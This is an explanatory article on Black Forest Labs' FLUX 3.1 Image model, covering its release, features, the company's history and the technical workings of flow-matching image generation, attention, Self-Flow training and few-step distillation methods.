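# FLUX 3.1 Image: Black Forest Labs' December 2026 image model

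## The release and the basic terms

FLUX 3.1 Image is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions and edits existing pictures on instruction. Black Forest Labs (BFL), a company headquartered in Freiburg, Germany, released it on 3 December 2026, nine weeks after its predecessor, FLUX 3 Image. People can use the model in Image Studio, BFL's own web tool, and developers can connect their software to it. BFL aims it mainly at businesses that need many images quickly.

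In its launch post, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), Black Forest Labs (BFL) calls the model "the fastest frontier image model in the world". In the industry, "frontier" loosely means the most capable current models, so a faster model that makes worse pictures wouldn't contradict the claim. The term has no agreed threshold, so whether the claim holds depends largely on which rivals are included. The headline figure is roughly three seconds to generate or edit an image at the smallest of BFL's three standard sizes, where the company's own charts show times from 2.7 to 4.5 seconds.

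BFL makes more modest claims about quality. It says the model produces better results than "almost every other model" and, citing a third-party ranking, names one that it beats, Google's Nano Banana 2.1. *FLUX 3.1 Builds a 1-Megapixel Image in About 3 Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks the model seventh for generating images and eighth for editing them. So BFL more or less concedes that better image models exist, but it claims that no other model offers this much quality this fast.

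### Uses and modes

BFL targets its image generation at anyone with a high-volume creative application, online retailers, and film and media studios. A retailer might run its whole catalogue through the model or offer virtual try-on, which shows shoppers a garment on a picture of themselves. Studios draft concept art and storyboards and want a character to look the same from one picture to the next. Companies that want their own model can also license FLUX models, train them further on their own products or house style with help from BFL's engineers, and run the result on their own machines.

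Much of this work is revision. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), a profile of the company, describes how image generators often change the face or the background when someone asks for a different jacket. That can make the output useless to a studio with an approved picture or a shop that must show the product as it is. The main new feature of FLUX 3.1 Image addresses this by letting the user brush over part of a picture to make a mask, a map of the pixels that may change, and then describe the edit. Users can also draw a bounding box, a rectangle that shows where an object or an edit should go, or specify an exact colour with a hex code, the six-character notation that web designers use. One of BFL's examples repaints a row of pink house fronts deep blue, using the code #0f0787.

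The model has a fast mode and a quality mode, both with the same features. BFL recommends fast mode for generating and editing images in bulk, and quality mode when typography, fine detail or consistency across several source images matters more. Quality mode costs twice as much per image but takes only about half a second longer at the smallest standard size.

### The vocabulary

In text-to-image generation, a user types a description, called a prompt, and the model returns a new picture. In image editing, the user supplies a picture along with the prompt, and the model returns a changed version of it. In one demonstration in BFL's launch post, the model edits a photograph of a villa with a swimming pool. It adds an inflatable flamingo to the water, then two sun loungers to the lawn, and leaves the house and sky unchanged.

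A reference image is a picture the user supplies as a source for something such as a face, a product, a painting style or a room. A request can include several. For example, a user might supply photographs of a person and a coat, and ask for the person to wear the coat. BFL says that FLUX 3 Image Klein, a smaller model from October 2026, accepts up to ten reference images. Each extra reference adds something that must stay recognisable in the result, which is presumably why BFL steers this kind of work towards quality mode.

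Models like these are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose outcome depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. "Weights" means nearly the same thing, and people tend to use it when they mean the file that holds the numbers. I use Klein as an example because BFL has published much more about it than about FLUX 3.1 Image. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the model has 5.6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 11.2 gigabytes, and a version that uses one byte each takes half that. The count covers only the part that makes the picture and leaves out the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers.

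Faisal notes that FLUX 3.1 Image's weights have no public download, so most users will have to send their requests to a company that runs the model. Anyone can download Klein's weights under a licence. Whoever holds a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and modify it.

Developers do that through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for how one program can use another. A photo-editing app, for example, sends the prompt, source pictures and chosen settings over the internet. BFL's servers run the model and return the finished image, and the app's maker pays per image. The person using the app may never learn which model made the image. When BFL opened its first API in 2024, VentureBeat described the appeal in a similar way, saying that a company with creative tools could add FLUX to them as an option if it was willing to pay.

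Latency is the wait from sending the request to receiving the finished image. It includes the network's computing time, any time spent in a queue behind other requests, any time the service takes to expand a short prompt into a longer one, and the time the data takes to travel in both directions. A model that runs very quickly on a given chip can therefore still feel slow through an API. In its post on Klein, BFL publishes computing times and API latencies separately, and the two are easy to confuse.

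The time also depends on the size of the picture, which BFL gives in megapixels (MP), or millions of pixels. Its 1K size is about 1 MP, which corresponds to a square of 1,024 pixels a side. Doubling the side quadruples the number of pixels, so 2K is about 4 MP and 4K is about 16 MP. BFL's 4K image has roughly twice as many pixels as a 4K television (3,840 by 2,160, or 8.3 MP), because "4K" describes only the width of the television's screen. Other companies may also define 4K differently, so their 4K timings may not be directly comparable with BFL's. Faisal gives the model's full range as 0.25 to 16.82 MP, in 15 aspect ratios.

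### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX 3.1

Before starting BFL, its founders became known in image generation for their work on latent diffusion, a method that processes the picture mostly in compressed form and so needs far less computing, and on Stable Diffusion, the model that brought the method to a mass public. Accounts differ slightly on how much credit they deserve. The company's press release on its funding, Black Forest Labs (2025), presents them as the researchers who pioneered latent diffusion, and VentureBeat called them the creators of Stable Diffusion. The programmer Simon Willison more cautiously described them as members of the team that created it (Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*).

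The company came out of stealth in August 2024 with FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the largest model beat Stable Diffusion 3 Ultra, Midjourney v6.0 and DALL·E 3 HD in BFL's internal tests. FLUX.1 reached a wide audience through Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, where people used it to make surreal and sometimes controversial pictures.

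Willison thought that BFL had found a workable business model by splitting up the family. It released the smallest and fastest version under a permissive licence, let people download the next one for non-commercial use only, and kept the weights of the "pro" models private. Klein and FLUX 3.1 Image are split in a similar way. BFL was also already promoting speed in October 2024, when it advertised FLUX1.1 [pro] as six times faster than the model it replaced.

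BFL added image editing in 2025 with FLUX.1 Kontext, a family of models trained to alter existing pictures, for example by adding or removing objects or putting the same character against a new background. The listings site Product Hunt dates the open version to 27 June 2025, after BFL had introduced the family. FLUX.2 followed in late November 2025. According to *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models* (2025), it consisted of four models, could combine several reference images and rendered text better than before.

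The current generation began on 23 July 2026 with FLUX 3, which BFL trained on images, video and audio together. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) argues that each of these records the same reality incompletely. A photograph shows where things are but not how they move, and a sound often reveals which objects collided. On this view, a model that learns from all three at once should understand each better. Several products with easily confused names have come out of that work in under five months.

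| Date in 2026 | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | FLUX 3 | The underlying model for images, video and audio, at first in early access |
| 4 August | FLUX 3 Video | Makes video clips of up to 20 seconds with sound |
| September | FLUX 3 Action | Predicts future video and robot movements together |
| 1 October | FLUX 3 Image | Generates and edits images |
| 15 October | FLUX 3 Image Klein | A smaller image model with downloadable weights |
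| 3 December | FLUX 3.1 Image | The successor to FLUX 3 Image |

Some reports confuse the two October releases. Faisal, for instance, dates FLUX 3 Image to 15 October, which is Klein's release date, and so puts about seven weeks between FLUX 3 Image and its successor. BFL's post of that day introduces only Klein, and compares its abilities with those of "the full FLUX 3 Image model".

FLUX 3 Image could already do much of what FLUX 3.1 Image can. It had bounding boxes and 4K output, and BFL advertised its "pixel-perfect" edits. The 3 December post presents mask-based editing as new, along with the gains in speed and ranking.

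### The company

BFL is small for a company that compares itself with Google. In a June 2026 speech to G7 leaders, which the company published as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Robin Rombach described BFL as a 90-person laboratory in Germany and the United States. By October the company put its headcount at 100, according to Move the Needle. Its American office is in San Francisco.

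Black Forest Labs has raised a lot of money per employee. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led its $31 million seed round in 2024 and then a Series A that the company did not announce at the time. On 1 December 2025 the company announced a $300 million Series B, led by Salesforce Ventures and AMP, the investor Anjney Midha's firm. The round valued the company at $3.25 billion and brought its total funding to more than $450 million, which implies a Series A of roughly $120 million. Move the Needle still reported the same total and valuation in October 2026.

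Most people who have used a FLUX model probably did so through another company's product. BFL names Adobe, Canva, Deutsche Telekom and Meta as partners that have built its models into their products or workflows, and The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs secures $300 million to accelerate its vision* adds Microsoft. BFL has reported that customers of Envato, a marketplace for design material, made more than 51 million images with FLUX, about a quarter of the images they generated there.

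Several of these partners are also investors in BFL, whose press release lists Canva and the venture arms of Adobe and Deutsche Telekom. Their business is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the models are good than a disinterested customer's would be. The chipmaker NVIDIA, also an investor, measured the computing times that BFL published for Klein.

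## How a FLUX model turns noise into an image

Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the example prompts that BFL published with FLUX 3.1 Image, including one for a silver metal flask standing on a pale grey surface. A FLUX model uses three networks to turn a prompt like this into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A transformer starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder then expands the compressed version into pixels.

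NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes this arrangement for Klein, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the same parts for the older FLUX.2. The announcement of FLUX 3.1 Image doesn't describe the model's design. The account below is therefore based on Klein, FLUX.2 and BFL's research, and applies to FLUX 3.1 only by inference.

### Latents and the autoencoder

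A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Many of these numbers are nearly redundant because neighbouring pixels are often almost the same, as on the grey surface behind the flask. Latent diffusion therefore runs the network on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent.

An autoencoder does that compression. Its encoder shrinks a picture into a latent, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the latent. Its developers train both together to make the rebuilt picture match the original. Generating a new picture uses only the decoder half of the autoencoder, since there is no source picture to compress. Editing also uses the encoder, to convert the user's source pictures into latents.

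The compression figures here are for FLUX.2, and Klein and FLUX 3.1 may use others. FLUX.2's autoencoder uses 32 numbers for each position in the latent, according to its settings file on Hugging Face. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026), a BFL research paper, explains that the system groups these positions into two-by-two squares for the transformer. Each group represents 16 × 16 pixels and holds 128 numbers. A 1 MP picture therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 groups and 524,288 numbers, a sixth as many as its pixels need.

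Stronger compression would further reduce the transformer's computation, but it makes other goals harder to achieve. In a 2025 comparison of autoencoders, Black Forest Labs describes three goals that conflict with one another: a small latent, a faithful reconstruction, and a latent whose structure a generative model can learn easily. The company concludes that its FLUX.2 autoencoder balances them best among those it tested. The decoder limits the fine detail of the final picture, so if it can't draw crisp small lettering from a latent, a better transformer won't fix that. Encoding and decoding a photograph also changes it slightly, even with no edits in between, which is a problem for the pixel-perfect edits the company promises.

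### Flow matching

The transformer turns a latent full of noise into the latent of a plausible picture. BFL trains it with rectified flow, a version of flow matching that several groups of researchers developed around 2022. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser et al., 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, combined rectified flow with a transformer for text-to-image generation. Its co-authors Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz now work at BFL, and the FLUX models descend fairly directly from that work. Black Forest Labs' page *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* still describes that earlier small model as a "rectified flow transformer".

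Training starts from pictures that already exist. The encoder converts one into a latent, x₀. The training program then draws a list of random numbers of the same length, ε, and picks a number t between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise to mix in:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, at a constant velocity of ε − x₀. The network f receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded prompt c, and has to predict that velocity. It never receives x₀ or ε separately. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the average squared error small:

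L = E‖f(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

The E stands for an average over many pictures, noise samples and values of t.

To make a new picture, the system runs the process backwards. It fills a latent with random numbers, sets t to 1, asks the network for the velocity and moves a short distance h against it:

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · f(xₜ, t, c)

It repeats this until t reaches 0. The rule is called Euler's method, and the Diffusers documentation lists an Euler scheduler as a component of FLUX.2.

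A latent with only two numbers can illustrate one step. Let the picture be x₀ = (0.8, −0.4) and the noise ε = (−0.6, 1.0). Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the mixture is (0.1, 0.3), and the true velocity is (−1.4, 1.4). Suppose the network predicts (−1.3, 1.5). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and training would adjust the parameters to reduce it. If the same network takes a step of h = 0.25 during generation, it moves the latent to (0.425, −0.075). A perfect prediction would have moved it to (0.45, −0.05), so the step leaves an error of 0.025 in each number, which later steps can partly correct.

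The model needs more than one step because the path is straight only for a known pair of picture and noise, and during generation the picture is unknown. When several pictures are possible, the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them. For example, a training set might contain just two equally common "pictures", the numbers +1 and −1. From a starting value of 0.5 at t = 1, both are equally likely, so an ideal network moves toward their average, 0. One full step would land exactly there, on a value that is neither picture.

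| t | Current value | Expected picture | Velocity | Value after a step of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.305 |
| 0.50 | 0.305 | 0.544 | −0.478 | 0.425 |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 1.000 | −2.301 | 1.000 |

The third column is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how likely each is given the current value. The velocity is the current value minus that average, all divided by t. After the first two steps the process leans only slightly towards +1, but that lean makes +1 more likely, and by the last step +1 is practically certain. Countless pictures match a prompt about a flask, and a single step from noise would produce something like a blurred average of them. Roughly speaking, the early steps determine which picture it will be, and the later ones add its detail. Distillation trains a model to work in fewer steps.

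The steps don't have to be equally long. Chefer and colleagues use a formula, which they credit to Esser's paper and to earlier BFL work, that moves a regular series of t values towards the noisy end:

t → αt / (1 + (α − 1)t)

For FLUX.2's autoencoder, α is set to 6.93 during generation, which moves the midpoint from 0.5 to about 0.87. Half of all steps therefore happen in the noisiest eighth of the path, where very different pictures are still possible. Training is shifted in the same direction, with a value of 4.63, so that the network trains more at high noise.

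The prompt affects every step, because the network receives c each time. Many systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique called guidance, which computes one velocity with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Chefer and colleagues used 50 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5 for the sample images in their paper.

### Tokens and attention

Each group of 128 numbers that the transformer receives is called a token. At FLUX.2's compression, a 1 MP image becomes 4,096 tokens, each covering one small square. The text encoder also supplies tokens, each representing a word or part of a word.

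A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. A typical block passes information between tokens, which is called attention, and also processes each token on its own. Attention lets the two sides of the flask match, because the token at one edge can draw on the token at the other within a single block, even if they are dozens of tokens apart. A network that could only compare neighbouring squares would need many layers to connect the two edges.

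In detail, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The block multiplies a token's query with the key of every token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. It divides the scores by a constant that keeps them in a manageable range and turns them into weights that add up to one:

weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / sum of the same expression over all tokens

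Here d is the length of the query. If one token's scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token receives a blend of the three values in those proportions. During training, the network learns to produce queries and keys that give high scores to tokens that are useful to each other.

This calculation doesn't depend on where a token is, so a shuffled picture would give the same weights. The models therefore need a way to mark positions. In their experiments on FLUX.2's transformer, Chefer and colleagues rotate each token's query and key by angles that depend on its position along three axes, so the score for a pair of tokens depends on how far apart they are. A still picture needs only two axes, and the third lets the same design handle video frames.

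The amount of computation in attention depends on the number of token pairs. Attention computes a score for each token with every token, itself included, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of scores. The table shows the effect at BFL's three standard sizes, for square pictures at FLUX.2's compression, excluding text tokens.

| Size | Pixels | Tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
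| 1K (1 MP) | 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 2K (4 MP) | 2,048 × 2,048 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 4K (16 MP) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 65,536 | 4.29 billion |

From 1K to 4K, the number of tokens grows 16-fold and the number of pairs 256-fold. The transformer's total work should grow by a factor between 16 and 256, because the part that processes each token separately grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Standard attention repeats the calculations for all these pairs in every block and at every step, so engineers who want faster high-resolution images spend a lot of effort on it.

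### Klein's design

BFL and NVIDIA have published enough about Klein to identify most of its parts. Its text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba that processes both language and images. FLUX.2 used one from the French company Mistral. A language model is useful for this step because prompts can be complicated. To follow "A red cup to the left of a blue book, with no handle", the system has to work out what is red, what is on the left and what lacks a handle. Using a model that has already learned a lot about language leaves the transformer with less to learn.

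The text encoder adds about 4 billion parameters to the image generator's 5.6 billion, so the whole system has nearly 10 billion. But the encoder needs to process the prompt only once per request, while the transformer runs at every step.

The transformer takes in up to three streams of tokens: one from the text, one from the noisy latent that will become the picture, and one from any reference images, which the autoencoder's encoder has converted into latents. According to NVIDIA, Klein first processes the streams independently and then combines them through joint attention. In joint attention, the tokens of all streams form one long list, and each token can take information from any other. A patch of the emerging picture can thus use the word "silver", the patch next to it and a photograph of the actual flask in the same operation.

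It helps to give text and image tokens separate parameters at first, because a token for the word "flask" has little in common numerically with a token for a noisy patch of metal. The small research models that Chefer and colleagues built on FLUX.2's design have 7 "double" blocks, which use separate parameters, followed by 14 "single" blocks, in which text and image tokens share parameters. The researchers chose those numbers for models of about 625 million parameters, so Klein, which is nine times as large, probably has more blocks, wider ones or both.

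Reference images also add a lot of computation because of joint attention. If each 1 MP reference adds 4,096 tokens, as it would at FLUX.2's compression with no further shrinking, one reference doubles the image tokens for a 1 MP picture and quadruples the pairs. With Klein's maximum of ten references, the same picture would have 45,056 image tokens and about 2 billion pairs, nearly half as many pairs as a 4K picture without references. This is an upper estimate, because a system can shrink its references first or reuse some results between steps.

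Klein comes in two versions with this same overall design. The base model is for companies and hobbyists who want to train it further, and the distilled model is for speed. Black Forest Labs says both build on what FLUX 3 learned, but it doesn't explain in the launch post how it got from the large model to the small one.

### Self-Flow

FLUX 3 builds on Self-Flow, a training method that Chefer and colleagues introduced in March 2026. Self-Flow is meant to help the network learn more from each training example, and it barely changes how the model generates images.

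The researchers argue that ordinary flow matching does too little to make a network learn what a picture shows. The network can often remove the noise from a patch by using the patches next to it, which are likely to have similar colours and textures. It can do this without representing that the patches form a hand, or that a hand has five fingers. Yet networks that do represent such things seem to generate better pictures.

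In 2024, other researchers dealt with this through a method called REPA, which also trains the network to make its internal numbers for a picture resemble those of DINOv2, an existing model that is good at recognising what pictures contain. REPA helps with images, but when Chefer and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with stronger recognition models, the generated pictures got worse, and the strongest model gave the worst result. For video, two of the three outside models they tried made the results worse. A company that wants to train one network on pictures, video and sound would also have to find a suitable outside model for each.

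Self-Flow gets the second goal from the network itself, by giving different parts of a picture different amounts of noise. Suppose the training program draws noise levels of 0.8 and 0.3. It applies 0.3 to a random quarter of the tokens and 0.8 to the rest, and gives this mixed version to the network in training, the "student". A second copy of the network, the "teacher", receives the same picture with all tokens at 0.3, the cleaner level. The student has to predict the velocity as usual, and also the internal numbers that the teacher computes from its cleaner version. To do that well, the student must use the cleaner tokens, wherever they are in the picture, to work out what the noisier ones contain.

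The teacher isn't a separately trained model. Its parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's, which at each update keeps 99.99% of the old value and takes 0.01% from the student. The student makes its prediction from a layer about 30% of the way through the network, and the target comes from a layer 70% of the way through the teacher, where the representation is more abstract. The total loss adds the two goals:

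L = L_gen + 0.8 · L_rep

L_gen is the flow-matching loss, with each token at its own noise level. L_rep is the negative cosine similarity between the student's prediction and the teacher's numbers, so it falls as the two point in more similar directions.

Using exactly two noise levels gave better quality than giving every token its own random level or replacing some tokens entirely with noise. The researchers think this is because a model generating a picture always works on a latent with the same amount of noise everywhere, which the other two training schemes rarely produced. Two levels keep the training closer to that condition.

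For their main experiments, the researchers trained models of about 625 million parameters with each method and measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of a recognition network's outputs for real and generated examples. Lower is better, and each row of the table has its own scale. SRA is a rival method that also uses no outside models.

| Task | Flow matching alone | Best outside model | SRA | Self-Flow |
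|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from text | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| Video from text | 50.95 | 49.59 | 49.75 | 47.81 |
| Audio from text | 148.87 | 148.88 | 147.22 | 145.65 |

Compared with plain flow matching, Self-Flow reduced the distance by about 12% for images, 6% for video and 2% for audio. These gains are modest, and SRA achieves most of the gain for images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Self-Flow scored 5.70 against REPA's 5.89, even though DINOv2 had learned from ImageNet. REPA did better there on two of the other measures, including one for how much of the variety in real pictures the model covers.

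The case for Self-Flow at BFL's scale depends more on how fast it trains and how its advantage grows with model size. In the text-to-image experiments, it reached a given quality about 2.8 times faster than REPA, measured in training steps. Each step takes more compute because the teacher also has to process the picture, but the researchers judge that the faster progress outweighs this. They also trained models at four sizes from 290 million to 1 billion parameters, and Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with each size. A 625-million-parameter model trained with Self-Flow beat a 1-billion-parameter model trained with REPA. If that trend continues to much larger models, the method is much more useful than the table suggests, but a trend over a factor of 3.4 in size is weak evidence about a model many times larger.

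Chefer and colleagues also tested which parts of the method improve the results. Removing the goal of matching the teacher made the ImageNet score worse by more than 4 points, and removing the mixed noise levels made it worse by more than 1. So most of the benefit comes from learning the teacher's representation, and mixed noise makes that learning more useful.

The experiment most relevant to FLUX 3 trained single models on images, video and audio together. The team tried five ways of weighting the three, some strongly favouring one of them. Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on every measure under all five, by 3% to 9% for images but sometimes by as little as 0.2% for audio. A larger Self-Flow model with 4 billion parameters rendered text in images visibly better than its flow-matching counterpart, although the paper shows this with selected examples rather than a score. When the researchers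 trained a video model further on 73,500 recordings of robots, the Self-Flow version learned faster and stayed ahead on tasks with several objects or stages.

Black Forest Labs says that it "significantly scaled up" computing and data for FLUX 3, but its launch post gives no amounts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the model's quality comes from Self-Flow and how much from the extra resources. The company says Self-Flow produced representations good enough for FLUX 3 Action, its 7-billion-parameter robot model, to need less than half the parameters of a leading rival, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano. If Self-Flow also lets image models be smaller, that would help explain how Klein can compete with larger models, and perhaps how FLUX 3.1 can be fast.

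### What is known about FLUX 3.1's design

Black Forest Labs' announcement of FLUX 3.1 Image covers features, prices, sizes and waiting times. It doesn't give the parameter count, name the text encoder, describe the autoencoder or mention Self-Flow. The company says little about training except that it trained the model to use references faithfully and edit precisely. The announcement doesn't describe the training data or say whether FLUX 3.1 is a further-trained version of FLUX 3 Image or a new model.

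FLUX 3.1 almost certainly uses flow matching. When BFL presented FLUX 3 in July, it said that all the planned capabilities came from the same flow-matching model, and a company is unlikely to replace its basic method in a point release. FLUX 3.1 probably also has the three-part layout with joint attention, since both FLUX.2 and Klein have it. It likely inherits the joint training on images, video and audio through FLUX 3 Image, but this is less certain.

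The compression is harder to infer. One of BFL's sample pictures measures 4,736 by 3,552 pixels. Both sides divide evenly by 16, as FLUX.2's autoencoder would require, and at that compression the picture has 65,712 tokens. But both sides also divide evenly by 32, so the dimensions would also fit an autoencoder that shrinks each side by a factor of 32. That would leave a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the token pairs, which would be one way to make a 4K model fast.

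The size of FLUX 3.1 is unknown. The FLUX 3 family includes models of different sizes, so the parameter counts of Klein and FLUX 3 Action are a poor guide to the flagship's. BFL's charts show 2.7 seconds for a 1 MP picture in fast mode, while the company measured 4.54 seconds for Klein through its API in October. The difference could equally come from a smaller model, fewer steps or spreading each request over more chips. The announcement doesn't say how many steps either mode uses, or whether fast mode and quality mode run the same network.

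## What determines generation time and how it is cut

The time a flow-matching model needs for one picture is roughly:

latency = fixed overhead + steps × passes per step × time per pass

A pass is one run of the latent through the whole transformer. Fixed overhead is the work done once per picture, such as encoding the prompt and decoding the finished latent. For an API user, it also includes queueing and network time.

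Distillation cuts the number of steps and the number of passes per step. Lower-precision arithmetic, sparse attention, more chips, a smaller network and a smaller image all shorten each pass. Caching lets the system skip parts of some passes. BFL hasn't said which of these methods FLUX 3.1 Image uses. The best public measurements, which are for Klein, give an idea of how much time each method can save.

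### Why guidance doubles the passes

The full name of guidance is classifier-free guidance, because an earlier technique needed a separate image classifier to do the same job. At each step, the system runs the transformer twice on the same noisy latent and combines the two velocities:

v = v₀ + s(v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the velocity with the prompt, v₀ is the velocity without it, and s is the guidance scale. If one number in the velocity is 0.4 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a scale of 3.5 turns it into 0.2 + 3.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.9. At a scale of 1 the formula gives v₁, so the system can skip the pass without the prompt. At other scales, each step takes two passes.

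Developers use guidance despite the extra computation because guided pictures usually look better and follow the prompt more closely, though they are also less varied. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, measured both effects on a model that drew small ImageNet pictures. Their guidance strength, w, equals s − 1. Between w = 0 and w = 4, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently, rose from 45 to 225. Lower is better for the Fréchet distance, which rises when pictures cover less of the range of real ones. It fell slightly at first, from 2.92 to 2.36 at w = 0.3, but rose to 23.94 at w = 4.

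Meng and colleagues removed the extra pass with guidance distillation. They trained a new network, the student, to produce in one pass what the original network, the teacher, produced by combining two. The student started as a copy of the teacher and took the guidance strength, w, as an additional input. They varied w at random during training so that users could still choose the amount of guidance. This stage halves the computation in each step without changing the number of steps.

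### Training a model to need fewer steps

Meng and colleagues then cut the steps with progressive distillation, which trains a student to cover two of the teacher's steps in one. This can work because the teacher always follows the same path from a given starting value. If the only possible pictures are +1 and −1, a four-step teacher that starts from 0.5 always reaches 0.305 halfway and ends at +1. A student can therefore learn that destination instead of producing the average.

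In the first round of training, the student learns to jump from 0.5 to 0.305 and then to 1.000, which takes two steps instead of four. That student then becomes the teacher for a new one, which learns to jump straight from 0.5 to 1.000. The averaging problem goes away because each starting value now has only one correct answer.

In the ImageNet experiment, the teacher took 1,024 guided steps, or 2,048 passes. Students matched it in 8 to 16 steps, which made them up to 256 times faster. Without guidance, one step wasn't enough. The Fréchet distance (lower is better) was 22.74 for one step, 4.14 for four and 2.79 for eight. For models that work on latents, such as Stable Diffusion, students matched the teacher on this measure in two to four steps.

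Errors build up from round to round in progressive distillation, and a fast model typically needs five rounds or more. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids these rounds. Its co-authors, then at Stability AI, included BFL's Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser.

In the adversarial method, the teacher generates a large set of example latents with guidance switched on, and the student generates its own in very few steps. The training program adds noise to both sets and runs them through the teacher's transformer. Small networks attached to the transformer's blocks, together called the discriminator, learn to distinguish the teacher's latents from the student's, while the student learns to make latents that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's. So the student doesn't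 have to reproduce the picture that the teacher would have made from the same noise.

Developers can also adjust the added noise to control which features the discriminator responds to. Heavy noise hides texture, so the discriminator responds mostly to overall shape, while light noise exposes fine detail. When Sauer and colleagues used too little noise, they got realistic patches that didn't form a coherent picture, and when they used too much, they lost fine detail.

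They applied the method to the 8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3. In comparisons by human raters, the distilled model needed four unguided steps to match the image quality of its teacher at 50 steps. It followed prompts slightly less well, and it sometimes merged separate objects, misplaced them or ignored words like "no". A distilled editing model matched its teacher in a single step, but users could no longer adjust the balance between staying close to the source picture and following the instruction. The student's size affected quality more than the teacher's did, which is a reason to cut steps before shrinking the network.

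BFL's first model family included a distilled model, FLUX.1 [schnell]. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), BFL says it trained the model with latent adversarial distillation but hasn't disclosed the teacher model or the full training recipe.

### Few-step methods in 2025 and 2026

*Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides current methods into those that imitate the teacher's path and those that imitate the overall distribution of its pictures. Progressive distillation imitates the path, as do consistency models, which learn to give the same final picture from any point along a path. Adversarial training imitates the distribution, and some newer methods combine both approaches.

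Distribution matching distillation (DMD), which Wu and colleagues used, is a prominent method of the distribution type. The student makes a picture in a few steps, and the training program adds noise to it. Two networks then estimate which change would make the noisy picture more probable. The frozen teacher bases its estimate on the kinds of pictures the teacher makes, while a helper network, which keeps training on the student's output, bases its estimate on the kinds the student makes. The difference between the estimates gives a direction that makes the picture more typical of the teacher and less typical of the student, and training adjusts the student accordingly. The estimates cancel out once the student makes the same kinds of pictures as the teacher.

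In practice, developers use DMD with a guided teacher, and the guidance seems to matter more than the theory suggests. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) splits the training signal into a part that matches the two distributions and a part that comes from guidance. It concludes that the guidance part is mainly responsible for turning a many-step model into a few-step one, while the matching part mainly keeps training stable. The student learns to reproduce the effect of guidance, so it needs only one pass per step.

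Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-Flow*, call this joint distillation of guidance and steps the prevalent approach. They argue that existing versions ignore how far the picture has developed, which leads to artifacts from too much guidance. Their method takes this into account and works with as few as two steps. For developers who can accept a few more steps, *Haste Makes Waste?* describes a shortcut method that aims for three to eight steps, stays closer to the teacher's velocities and takes much less time to train than adversarial distillation.

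Wu and colleagues' results give a good idea of how much quality a large current model loses when it is distilled. They distilled Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 from 80 passes to 4, using both the base model and a version with further training as teachers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 scored the pictures for 1,800 test prompts. The table gives Gemini's score first and GPT's second, and higher is better.

| Model | Passes | All prompts | Text-heavy prompts |
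|---|---|---|---|
| Base teacher | 80 | 3.41 / 4.09 | 3.08 / 3.73 |
| Further-trained teacher | 80 | 3.74 / 4.26 | 3.41 / 3.88 |
| Distilled student | 4 | 3.56 / 4.15 | 3.00 / 3.75 |

Overall, the student beat the base teacher and came fairly close to the further-trained one with a twentieth of the passes. It lost most on pictures with a lot of text, where its Gemini score was 0.41 lower than the further-trained teacher's. This is unsurprising, because small lettering has to be exactly right.

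The results in the table were hard to achieve. The student trained on text-heavy prompts rendered text worst of all, with a Gemini score of 1.97, compared with 3.12 for a student trained only on portraits. When Wu and colleagues used the further-trained teacher throughout, the student improved at first and then began to produce distorted pictures. They had to use the base teacher alone for the first three of the student's four steps and bring in the further-trained one for the fourth. Applying a published method to a good slow model therefore doesn't guarantee a good fast one.

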